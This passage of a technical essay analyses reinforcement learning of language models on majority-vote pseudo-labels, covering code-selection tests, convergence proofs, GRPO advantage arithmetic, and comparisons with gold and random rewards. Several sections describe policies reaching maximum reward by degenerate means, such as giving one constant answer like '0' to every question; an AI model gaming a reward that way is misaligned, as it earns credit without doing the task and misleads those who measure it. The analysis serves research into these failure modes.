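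A shared misreading removes that protection by putting many wrong programs in one group. In the earlier example, the model misread "first and last" as "first to last", and all five wrong programs passed all four wrong tests and failed all six right ones. Under the third assumption, with θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₀ = 0.1, a wrong program has about a 5-in-a-million chance of this result.

The tests can also add no information beyond a majority vote, even when programs and tests are sampled independently. Suppose the model reads a problem correctly with probability p and otherwise misreads it in one particular way, whether it is writing a program or a test. Suppose also that it makes no other mistakes and that every test distinguishes the two readings. Out of N programs and M tests, about pN programs and pM tests follow the correct reading. CodeT then scores the correct group at about p²NM and the wrong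 one at about (1 − p)²NM, so the correct group wins only if p exceeds one half. Taking the square root of the group's size doesn't change that threshold.

In a related setting, Menet and colleagues measured how much worse a model does when it relies on its own tests. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revised its programs over ten rounds using test results. On the hard BigCodeBench tasks, it reached 63.8 percent with the benchmark's real tests and 33.1 percent with tests it wrote itself, no better than its starting score. On LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include worked examples, it reached 72.1 percent with either kind of test. The real tests also supply details missing from the task description, so the gap on BigCodeBench doesn't come only from shared misreadings, but it does show that a model can't recover missing requirements by testing its programs against its own interpretation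 of the task.

The first assumption, that all correct programs behave alike, is also doubtful. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, examined 1,345 sets of 16 programs from another system that generates both code and tests. In 571 sets, at least one program passed the held-out tests, and in 156 of those, at least two of the passing programs gave different results on the model's own tests. Each problem had at most eight held-out tests, so some of the programs that passed were probably wrong.

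### Two explanations for one passing matrix

Chen and colleagues also use the name B4 for the selector they derived from their model. It scores each group by how probable the whole passing matrix would be if that group were correct, with a prior belief that θ₀ is small. They report a relative improvement of up to 50 percent over the strongest simpler rule in the hardest cases. Menet and colleagues later found that a rule giving partial credit for passing tests did better than B4 on two benchmarks and about equally well on a third.

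More exact calculation doesn't help B4 either. Cai computed each program's probability of being correct exactly under B4's assumptions. With B4's default settings, this produced the same top choices as the standard method in all 6,456 comparisons.

The deeper limit is that a passing matrix may not contain enough information to identify the correct group. Cai proves this by constructing two situations that produce statistically identical matrices. With two tests and one convenient choice of numbers, they look like this:

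| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two tests | both right | both wrong |
| Programs that are correct | 96% | 1% |
| Chance that a wrong program passes each test | 50% | 99% |
| Programs that pass both tests | 97% | 97% |
| Programs that fail both tests | 1% | 1% |
| Group to choose | passes both | fails both |

In both situations, the remaining 2 percent of programs pass exactly one test. Sampling more programs can't distinguish the two situations, because the probabilities match however many are sampled. If a selector uses only the matrix, its success rates in the two situations add up to at most 99 percent, so a selector that is nearly always right in one is nearly always wrong in the other.

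In the second situation, the wrong programs and the wrong tests share a mistake. B4's default settings give this situation very little weight because they set a low value for θ₀, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Chen and colleagues had some evidence for that choice. When they measured θ₀ for five models on HumanEval, it was close to zero on most problems, so shared mistakes were uncommon on those short functions. But measuring θ₀ required reference solutions, which aren't available when a model trains without correct answers.

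## Mathematical analysis: what optimisation does to the vote

When a frozen model votes, nothing further depends on the result. In training, each vote changes the policy that casts the next one. The simplest way to study this is to give every question its own parameters, so that training on one question has no effect on the others. In such a tabular policy, each possible answer a has one adjustable number, its logit z_a, and its probability is

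$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Real language models share their parameters between questions, so results for tabular policies carry over only in part.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The right one, A, has probability 0.3, and the wrong ones, B and C, have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. B wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label. Responses ending in B get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 0.4. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage is 0.6 for B and −0.4 for A and C.

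In a tabular policy, the gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's probability times its advantage. A step of size 1 therefore adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to B's logit and subtracts 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from each of the logits of A and C.

| | A (right) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After one step with B as the pseudo-label | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| After ten steps with B as the pseudo-label | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
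| After one step with a gold reward | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

One step based on the gold answer puts A ahead, while one based on the vote leaves A further behind. If B keeps winning the vote, B passes 95 percent after 17 steps.

### The initial favourite takes over

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Under gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward, the probability of y*, the policy's most likely answer to a question, converges to 1. This holds whether or not y* is correct. If it is wrong, the policy ends up giving that answer every time and earning full reward for it.

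The proposition assumes that the policy is tabular, that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as a smooth flow without sampling noise, and that the penalty for drifting from the reference model is too weak to matter. The proof also assumes that y* wins every vote.

The last step of the proof has a gap. Zhang and colleagues show that the log-probability of y* keeps rising and can't exceed zero, and conclude that it reaches zero. But a quantity that keeps rising below a ceiling may level off before it gets there. For a tabular policy, the gap is easy to close. Writing p for the probability of y*, the rate of growth is

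$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2\Big[(1-p)^2+\sum_{a\neq y^*}p_a^2\Big]$$

This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so growth can stop only at 1. For B in the example, the formula gives 0.16 × (0.36 + 0.18) = 0.086, close to the 0.089 that B gained in one step.

The same formula describes training with a gold reward if y* stands for the right answer. In theory, such training can raise the right answer's probability from any value above zero to 1, although the factor p² makes a rare answer grow very slowly at first. Training with a majority vote can do this only for an answer that is already the most probable.

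The assumption that the most likely answer wins every vote is harder to defend. If answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, B wins about three in four votes among 64 rollouts, and only half of the votes among ten. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves a version of the result without this assumption. It gives each answer its expected reward, which is its chance of winning the vote with ties broken at random. Each update then multiplies the answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with that reward. If every answer starts with some probability and one answer is strictly the most likely, that answer's probability again goes to 1.

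The theorem holds with as few as two rollouts. In a vote between two rollouts, each answer wins exactly as often as the policy gives it, so the vote is no more accurate than a single response. The policy still converges on its most likely answer, because that answer has the largest expected reward in every round and its lead keeps growing.

*PowerFlow* covers only this averaged process and explicitly leaves out training on sampled votes, where luck plays a part. *The Race Is Decided Early!* gives the update for one sampled group, with the counts N_a in place of probabilities. In a group of G rollouts with majority share f, the logit of answer a moves by

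$$\xi_a=\omega(f)\,\frac{N_a}{G}\,\big(\mathbf 1\{a\text{ wins}\}-f\big)$$

where ω(f) is 1 if the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward. Ten rollouts that split 3, 4 and 3 reproduce the step in the example exactly. If they happen to split 4, 3 and 3 instead, A wins the vote. One step of size 1 then takes the probabilities to 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, and A has become the favourite.

Early luck can therefore decide which answer comes to dominate, and it can favour a wrong answer as easily as a correct one. Luck matters less when the steps are small, because many votes take place before any answer builds up a lead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* develops this into a law for which answer training settles on for each question.

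### What the proposition predicts about accuracy

If real models behaved this way, training would make each question's favourite answer the only one the model gives. Votes would no longer miss the favourite by chance, but wrong favourites would remain, so pass@1 would end at the fraction of questions whose favourite was right at the start. Suppose the right answer is the favourite on half of the questions, with a probability of 0.6, while on the other half the favourite is wrong and the right answer has a probability of 0.3. Pass@1 would rise from 45 to 50 percent, because the gain on the first half (from 0.6 to 1) is larger than the loss on the second (from 0.3 to 0).

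Taking a new vote at every step would also be pointless, since the label would never change. The result would be the same as voting once and training on the winners, as Huang and colleagues did in 2022. But Zuo and colleagues report a model that finished more than 20 points above its initial voting accuracy. A tabular policy could do that only with a great deal of luck.

Zhang and colleagues call their proposition "Model Collapse" and use it to explain why majority voting loses accuracy in their training runs. It explains how accuracy can fall on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, but not how a model could come to give one answer to nearly every question, as in Shafayat and colleagues' failed runs. In a tabular policy, which learns each question separately, the model becomes more reliable on questions where the most common answer is right and has a safe lead.

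### One answer for every question

A policy earns the maximum average reward of 1 whenever all its rollouts on each question agree. Giving the same response to every prompt, the behaviour Shafayat and colleagues describe, is therefore one optimum. Zhang and colleagues give the example of answering "0" to every maths problem.

Many other policies also earn the maximum reward. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways to assign one answer to each problem. A policy that always follows any one of these assignments earns the maximum reward. One assignment is the answer key, and 1,000 give the same answer to every problem. They all earn the same reward, so the outcome of training depends on where the policy starts and which assignment it can learn most easily. Shafayat and colleagues expect a constant answer, which doesn't require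 reading the question, when it is easier to learn than solving the problems.

The penalty for drifting from a reference model breaks the tie, but only weakly. A model can always answer a with the least divergence by keeping the reference model's usual responses that end in a and dropping the rest. The divergence is then ln(1/p₀(a)) per question, where p₀(a) is the probability that the reference model answers a. Shafayat and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001. If the divergence is a sum over the whole response, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.001 for an answer with a reference probability of 0.4, and by about 0.014 for an answer with a probability of one in a million.

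Among policies that always give the same answer to a given question, the best one under this penalty gives the answer that was most likely before training, as in the proposition. Giving one constant answer to every question is worse by little more than a hundredth of the maximum reward, so the penalty does little to prevent this if something else in training pushes the policy towards it.

A policy that reaches any of these optima also tends to stay there. GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that implementations typically mask or skip such a group's prompt. Unanimous wrong answers therefore produce no updates that could correct them.

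### Advantages from the majority share

Under GRPO, the size of an update depends on how lopsided the vote was. With a majority share of v, the mean reward is v, and the variance is

$$v(1-v)^2+(1-v)v^2=v(1-v)$$

Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the square root of the variance gives

$$A_{\text{supporter}}=\frac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad A_{\text{dissenter}}=\frac{-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

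Supporters are the rollouts that gave the winning answer, and dissenters are the others. *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 instead of N. This makes every advantage 1.6 percent smaller in a group of 32 and 6.5 percent smaller in a group of eight.

The supporters' advantages sum to vN√((1−v)/v) = N√(v(1−v)), and the dissenters' sum to −N√(v(1−v)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the two sums are equal and opposite for any reward of 0 or 1. The magnitude of either sum measures the total push the group gives to the policy.

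| Majority share v | Each supporter | Each dissenter | Total push in a group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 12.8 |
| 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 13.9 |
| 31/32 | +0.18 | −5.57 | 5.6 |

The total push peaks at 16, when half of the rollouts support the winner. Two recent papers base warnings on the individual advantages, one using the top row of the table and the other the bottom row.

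### Weak majorities

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on hard questions, where answers scatter and the most common one gets few votes. Each rollout that gave this answer then has a large advantage, so a few rollouts can dominate the update, and if their answer is wrong, GRPO quickly reinforces it. The paper proposes Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning, which withholds the positive label when the vote is weak.

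The table supports this concern, with a qualification. Each supporter's advantage is about 3.5 times as large at v = 0.2 as at v = 0.75, but there are fewer supporters, so the total push is slightly smaller. It is still large for an answer that, going by Wang and colleagues' results, is more likely to be wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation only partly explains this. Without the division, the total push is Nv(1−v), which also changes little, from 5.1 at v = 0.2 to 6.0 at v = 0.75. The division matters more for very weak votes. If two of 32 rollouts support the winner, the push is 48 percent of its maximum with the division and 23 percent without it.

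Concentrating the update in a few rollouts also reinforces their incidental wording, because a supporter's wording receives the same boost as its answer. These effects on wording tend to average out across 16 supporters, but not across two or three.

### Near-unanimous majorities

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which a false consensus grows and v approaches 1. The supporters' advantage then goes to zero and the dissenters' penalty goes to minus infinity. The paper argues that this punishes exploration and drives the policy towards a single answer, which it calls entropy collapse. It also argues that GRPO's limit on how far each update can move a token's probability doesn't help, because the limit leaves the sign of the advantage unchanged.

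The formulas are correct, but the penalty can't diverge in a finite group. The most lopsided vote that still has a dissenter is N − 1 to 1, which gives the lone dissenter an advantage of −√(N−1). That is −2.65 in the groups of eight that Chen and colleagues used for JURY-RL, and −5.57 in a group of 32. If that last sample also agrees with the majority, the vote is unanimous and every advantage is zero.

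Each dissenter is penalised heavily, but the total push is modest because there are so few dissenters. When a group splits 31 to 1, the push is about a third of its maximum. If 1 percent of the policy's responses dissent, only about 27 percent of groups of 32 contain a dissenter, and the rest give no push.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change the speed of training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, the push on a question is proportional to √(p(1−p)) with the division and to p(1−p) without it, where p is the probability of earning the reward. Near unanimity, the first expression shrinks much more slowly. At p = 31/32, it is 35 percent of its maximum, while the second is 12 percent of its own. In the example with answers A, B and C, B passes 95 percent after six steps with the division and after 17 without it.

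*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the same effect as a change of objective, with GRPO in effect maximising the arcsine of √p instead of p. Both objectives are highest at p = 1, so the policy would end up giving a single answer to each question even without the growing penalty, which only speeds this up.

In ordinary GRPO training with an answer key, the advantages follow the same formulas, with v as the fraction of correct rollouts. If the policy solves a question in 31 of 32 rollouts, the one wrong rollout gets an advantage of −5.57. Penalties like this are routine on nearly solved questions, where they only remove the remaining errors. With majority voting, the same penalty does harm when the consensus is already wrong, so it doesn't explain how the consensus became wrong.

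Direct evidence also shows that collapse doesn't need the diverging penalty. Shafayat and colleagues trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, a dissenter's advantage is never below −1, the value for a lone dissenter among 32 rollouts. Their runs still collapsed, and token entropy was high afterwards, whereas the JURY-RL argument predicts that it would shrink.

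### Questions that share parameters

The analysis is probably missing the effect that training on one question has on the answers to others. A language model has no separate logits for each question, so an update that makes "0" more likely on one question can make it more likely on others too.

An invented example shows how this can overturn a correct majority. There are eleven questions, each with two possible answers, 0 and 7. On ten of them, 0 is right and the policy gives it 60 percent of the time. On the eleventh, 7 is right and the policy gives it 70 percent of the time. Every majority is right, so with enough rollouts, the majority-vote reward and the gold reward give the same first update. Each question has its own parameter, which shifts the balance between 0 and 7 on that question only, and a shared parameter shifts the balance on all eleven.

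In the first step, the ten questions push the shared parameter towards 0 with a total force of 2.4, and the eleventh pushes back with 0.21. With a step size of 1, the probability of 7 on the eleventh question falls from 70 to 24 percent, even though that question's own parameter moved the right way. From here the two rewards differ:

- **Majority vote:** the pseudo-label for the eleventh question is now 0. All eleven questions push towards 0, and nothing pushes back.
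- **Gold reward:** the answer key still says 7. Once the other ten questions are nearly solved, their push fades, and 7 is back above 50 percent after 11 steps in total.

The outcome depends on how many questions favour the same answer. When the number of questions favouring 0 is three instead of ten, 7 falls to 61 percent on the remaining question and then recovers, even under the majority vote.

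The same arithmetic can describe an improvement. Suppose that 0 is the result of a sound method, 7 is the result of a common mistake, and the right answer to the eleventh question is 0. The initial majority on that question is then wrong, and training on the other ten corrects it. Shared parameters could in this way raise accuracy above the initial voting accuracy, as in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, but they could also spread one answer to every question. Which of these happens depends on what the winning answers have in common.

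Measurements on a real model support the idea that whether errors share a pattern matters more than how many there are. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the updates from faulty rewards with the update from a gold reward, on responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When 20 percent of the rewards were wrong at random, the update's alignment with the gold update was about 1, where 1 is full alignment. When the same share was wrong but the errors followed one rule across all questions, alignment fell to 0.29. Majority voting's own errors were mostly specific to each question, so they largely cancelled out.

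Training may change that balance. Once all the sampled solutions to a question agree, that question stops contributing to the update. If this happens for 80 of 100 questions, the whole update comes from the other 20, where the vote is still split and the pseudo-label is more likely to be wrong. A gold reward would still push the policy towards right answers on those 20, but a majority vote pushes it towards whichever answer wins. If the same answer often wins, the policy can start giving it on questions it had already solved, because all questions share the same parameters.

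## Comparisons with training on correct answers

Mathematical analysis can't determine whether training on majority votes corrects or reinforces a model's most common answers when they are wrong, because real models share parameters between questions. A more direct test is to train the same model twice, once on votes and once on correct answers, and compare the results. On maths problems, the model trained on votes has often scored within a few points of the one trained on correct answers. But one team got most of the same gain by assigning rewards at random, so a large gain doesn't by itself show that the votes were useful.

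### Training on the test questions

Zuo and colleagues measure accuracy on the same questions they train on, and they restart from the original model for each benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. At 16 responses per problem, the AIME scores correspond to 62 correct responses out of 480 before training and 193 after.

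The method failed where the model performed poorly before training. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the same model fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the untrained model's votes gave little information about the correct answer. Mistral-Nemo, an open general-purpose model, started at 0.8 percent on AIME, or about 4 correct responses in 480, and ended at zero.

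For AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues reported an improvement of 159 percent in the first version of their paper and 211 percent in the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Both figures describe a rise of about 27 percentage points. The 159 percent is based on one greedy response per problem. When tested this way, the model solved 5 of the 30 problems before training (16.7 percent) and 13 after it (43.3 percent). The 211 percent is based on average accuracy over 16 responses, which started lower, so nearly the same gain is a larger percentage. Zuo and colleagues took the 16.7 percent from another team's evaluation, which may have used different settings.

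The greedy scores allow a rough comparison with models that other teams trained on labelled questions. Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC (a set of somewhat easier competition problems), the vote-trained model scored 65.0 percent. Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same starting model on 8,900 labelled problems, scored 62.0 percent. Zuo and colleagues write that their model beat every model trained on large labelled datasets on AIME 2024, but their table lists 43.3 percent for both their model and Oat-Zero. They concede that the comparison looks unfair, since only their model was trained on the test questions.

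### Votes and the answer key side by side

A fairer comparison trains on the same questions with both rewards. Zuo and colleagues did this on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They call the run that used correct answers "RL (leakage)", because it leaks the test answers into training, and treat it as the upper limit for their method. Accuracy with majority voting stayed close to that limit throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues also report that the two rewards performed about equally well early in their runs.

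MATH-500 is a favourable benchmark for this comparison. The two rewards are identical when the majority answer is right, so the curves can differ only because of questions where it is wrong. AIME 2024 would have been a harder test, since the majority answer was right on only 37 percent of its problems at the start.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, compared the two rewards using separate training and test questions. (This is not the team that proved the convergence result for majority voting.) They trained six models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. The table covers three of them, each trained separately on the 7,500 training questions of MATH and on DAPO-14k, a collection of about 14,100 maths questions. "Gold" is the reward for matching the correct answer, and "vote" is the reward for matching the majority answer. Scores are percentages.

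| Model | Training questions and reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| | MATH, gold | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| | MATH, vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| | DAPO-14k, gold | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| | DAPO-14k, vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
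| | MATH, gold | 78.6 | 89.8 | 51.2 | 15.0 |
| | MATH, vote | 77.4 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 10.1 |
| | DAPO-14k, gold | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
| | DAPO-14k, vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before training | 39.2 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| | MATH, gold | 47.0 | 77.9 | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| | MATH, vote | 46.8 | 78.8 | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| | DAPO-14k, gold | 49.4 | 78.2 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| | DAPO-14k, vote | 42.8 | 71.0 | 17.6 | 8.7 |

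When the three models are trained on MATH, the vote trails the gold reward on MATH-500 by 2.8, 1.2 and 0.2 points. When they are trained on DAPO-14k, it trails by 8.0, 10.2 and 6.6. Switching to DAPO-14k, the larger set, raised every model's MATH-500 score under the gold reward but lowered it under the vote. Matching the gold reward on one training set is therefore weak evidence that the vote will match it on another. The vote probably did worse with DAPO-14k because it was wrong more often on that set, though these scores alone can't confirm it.

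The gap also widens on harder tests. On AMC, both Qwen3 models score 5 to 6 points lower with voting than with the gold reward, even after training on MATH, the training set better suited to voting. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school problems, voting beats the gold reward in four of the six comparisons.

Some effects of the training hardly depended on the reward. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, which has no programming problems, raised its score on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark from 23.4 to 30.5 percent with either reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at following instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 57.3 percent to 47.5 percent with the gold reward and 48.0 percent with the vote.

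### Easy questions that the models were failing

Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 27.8 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. A model that can solve the competition problems can surely solve most of the grade-school ones, so something other than mathematical ability must have lowered its GSM8K score, such as answers in a form that the grading script couldn't read or responses that never stopped. Training with either reward raised the GSM8K score to nearly 90 percent, and much of that 60-point gain probably came from fixing this problem.

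Zuo and colleagues find the same pattern when they split MATH-500 by its official difficulty levels and train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on each level separately.

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | +45.4 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | +43.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
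| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | +40.0 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | +26.2 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | +16.8 | 1,751 | 985 |

Zuo and colleagues say the gains shrink at the harder levels because the model has too little prior knowledge there for training on majority votes to help as much. That fits the last column of gains, but it doesn't explain why the untrained model did worse at level 1 than at levels 2, 3 and 4, or why it wrote its longest responses to the easiest questions.

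One possible explanation is the length limit of 3,072 tokens. If every level 1 response that finished was as short as the responses after training, and every other response ran to the limit, then an average of 2,339 tokens means that about 70 percent of responses hit the limit. If those all scored zero, the remaining 30 percent must have been right about 86 percent of the time to produce an accuracy of 25.9 percent. Learning to finish could then by itself account for the whole gain at level 1. At level 5, the same calculation gives 37 percent of responses hitting the limit and 35 percent of the finished ones correct, which is close to the 39.2 percent that the model reached after training.

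This is an inference from averages. A response that runs on may have given a readable answer early and then repeated itself, and a model that reasons better may also write less. Running the untrained model again with a much higher length limit would help separate these possibilities. Even if the inference is right, the gain is useful, because a model that finishes its answers is more useful than one that doesn't. But a developer could get that improvement with a better prompt or stopping rule, without training on majority votes.

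Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection against seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared the starting scores in these papers with those in official releases and standardised evaluations. In most of the seven, the starting score was far too low, and in quite a few, the trained model scored worse than its own starting model did when properly evaluated. They list simple remedies: the correct answer format, better parsing, the recommended temperature, the same token limit and a few worked examples in the prompt. They argue that training hasn't given a model new reasoning ability if it mainly teaches the model to cope with the evaluation format.

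### Rewards that carry no information

Of those seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the most awkward control for majority voting. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on a separate set of maths questions, changing only the rule that assigned the rewards between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
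|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 responses from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer, on only those questions where the vote was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss, regardless of the response | +21.4 |
| Anything inside the answer box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Because the labels stayed fixed, the majority-vote run measures how good the votes are as labels, with no feedback loop.

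The third row is the most relevant to voting. Shao and colleagues used the answer key to find the questions the majority got wrong, then trained only on those, rewarding the majority's wrong answer. The gain was only 3 points smaller than with the full set of votes, so for this model and benchmark, the size of the gain is a very poor guide to how often the votes were right. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels help. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. Also, a response must reach a readable answer to match any label.

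Differences of a few points between these rewards are not consistent between accounts. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier account by one of the paper's co-authors, reports gains of 24.6 points for correct answers, 23.2 for majority votes and 15.8 for random rewards. Rewarding a filled answer box gave a gain of 19.8 points there, more than random rewards, but a much smaller gain in the paper. Both accounts put majority voting within about 2 points of the answer key.

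### How a random reward can raise accuracy

Random rewards can't teach a model any mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues found one such ability, which was writing Python code as part of a solution. Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to MATH-500 contained code, although the model couldn't run it and made up the output. These solutions were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for solutions without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code above 95 percent.

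To test whether writing code raised accuracy or was only correlated with it, Shao and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, a gain about half as large as that from training on correct answers. The same sentence made the Llama models much less accurate, because they did not already tend to solve problems with code.

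After 150 steps, 47 percent of solutions contained code when the model was rewarded for matching the correct answer, 72 percent when it was rewarded for matching the majority answer, and 82 percent when rewards were random. With correct answers, code use rose and then dropped as the model got better at reasoning in words, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign of real learning. On that reading, the model trained on majority answers learned something beyond the habit of writing code, but less than the model trained on correct answers.

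Shao and colleagues propose that random rewards can improve a model because GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With random rewards, a response is as likely to be reinforced as discouraged, so without the limit the updates cancel on average. The limit cuts off some updates and leaves others, so they no longer cancel exactly. The researchers argue that the remainder strengthens the model's existing tendencies. When they switched the limit off, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, although some runs improved by luck. The same limit applies when the reward comes from votes, so it may also explain some of the gain from majority voting.

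Code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to solutions containing Python, wrong labels still produced the same gain on MATH-500, although the reward for filling the answer box stopped helping. Almost any reward may also strengthen the habit of avoiding repetition. This would shorten responses, and responses did become shorter in the experiments of Zuo and colleagues.

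### Models from other families

Random rewards don't improve every model, so accuracy gains from voting can still be meaningful. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo2, a family whose developers publish the training data. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to improve the Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

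That makes Llama a cleaner test of voting, because its gains are less likely to be ones that any reward would produce. *Co-rewarding* reports that voting nearly matched correct answers on one training set but fell well short on the other. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on MATH gained 7.6 points on MATH-500 with voting and 7.8 with correct answers. When trained on DAPO-14k, it gained 3.6 points with voting and 10.2 with correct answers.

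Evidence on test-time reinforcement learning conflicts. In the first version of their paper, Zuo and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 47.8 to 61.8 percent on MATH-500 but stayed at one of 30 problems on AIME 2024. They later extended the method to 14 models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families and claim good results. But when Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 steps on ten models, the Qwen models improved about as much as they did when trained on correct answers, and most of the others didn't improve. Zuo and colleagues stress that the method is sensitive to settings such as the temperature and the number of passes through the questions, so the choice of settings could explain either result.

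### Questions the model may have seen before

Gains on Qwen models may instead come from memorisation. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 survey of research on faulty reward checks, describes a test in which a model tries to complete a problem from the first 60 percent of its text. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8 percent. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

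If a model has already seen a problem and its solution through contamination but recalls the answer only some of the time, the recalled answer still wins the vote when the model's errors are scattered. Training then makes the recall reliable. Both the vote's accuracy and the final score are high, but neither shows how the model would do on problems it hasn't seen. The model's ability to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that it also remembers the answer, but it is a good reason to distrust MATH-500 as a test of this model.

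*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, so its training questions are probably new to the model. This is evidence against overlap in the training questions, but not in the benchmark. The paper also proposes a model of misaligned rewards to explain how random rewards can help without contamination. It agrees with Shao and colleagues that clipping makes the model's output less varied, and finds that lower entropy isn't enough to raise accuracy.

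*Checking the Checkers* describes another view, that the starting model's strength determines the gains, because the clipping effect is too small to act as a signal and gains also appear outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers some support. It trains versions of OLMo-2 on random rewards and finds that two starting models respond differently to identical rollouts with identical rewards. On this view, random updates can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples, so a model's potential gains depend on which useful behaviour it can already produce when prompted. The survey considers the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

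These explanations can all be partly true. Under any of them, researchers can't attribute a Qwen2.5-Math model's gain on an old benchmark to majority voting without comparing it to a run trained with random rewards.

### Fresh questions, longer runs and larger models

Zuo and colleagues have some evidence that their model did more than memorise the answers it had voted for. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others, and it improved substantially in every case. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on overfitting. Memorised answers to AIME problems would not help on AMC. But the benchmarks were all maths competitions, and a model that had learned to finish its responses or to reason in code would do better on each of them.

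Problems written after a model's training data ends are a better test, and AIME 2025 meets that condition for every model that Shao and colleagues used. The correct-answer reward had a clear advantage on it. The other rewards did less well than on AIME 2024, changing accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, even random rewards had raised accuracy by 10.2 points, against 15.3 for correct answers. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the test has only thirty problems and one problem more or less shifts a greedy score by 3.3 points.

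The comparisons also depend on when training stops. The vote-trained models of Zhang and colleagues eventually collapsed on both training sets. A collapsed model could hardly score 79.8 percent on MATH-500, so that score presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues monitored training with 5,000 labelled questions from the MATH test split. A developer without labelled answers would need another way to decide when to stop.

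These comparisons are also limited by model size. The largest model that Zuo and colleagues trained has 32 billion parameters, and the six in *Co-rewarding* have 8 billion or fewer. The comparisons come from universities and research institutes, so they don't show whether frontier developers train on votes or how the reward would behave in those developers' much larger models.

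## Long training runs and collapse into one answer

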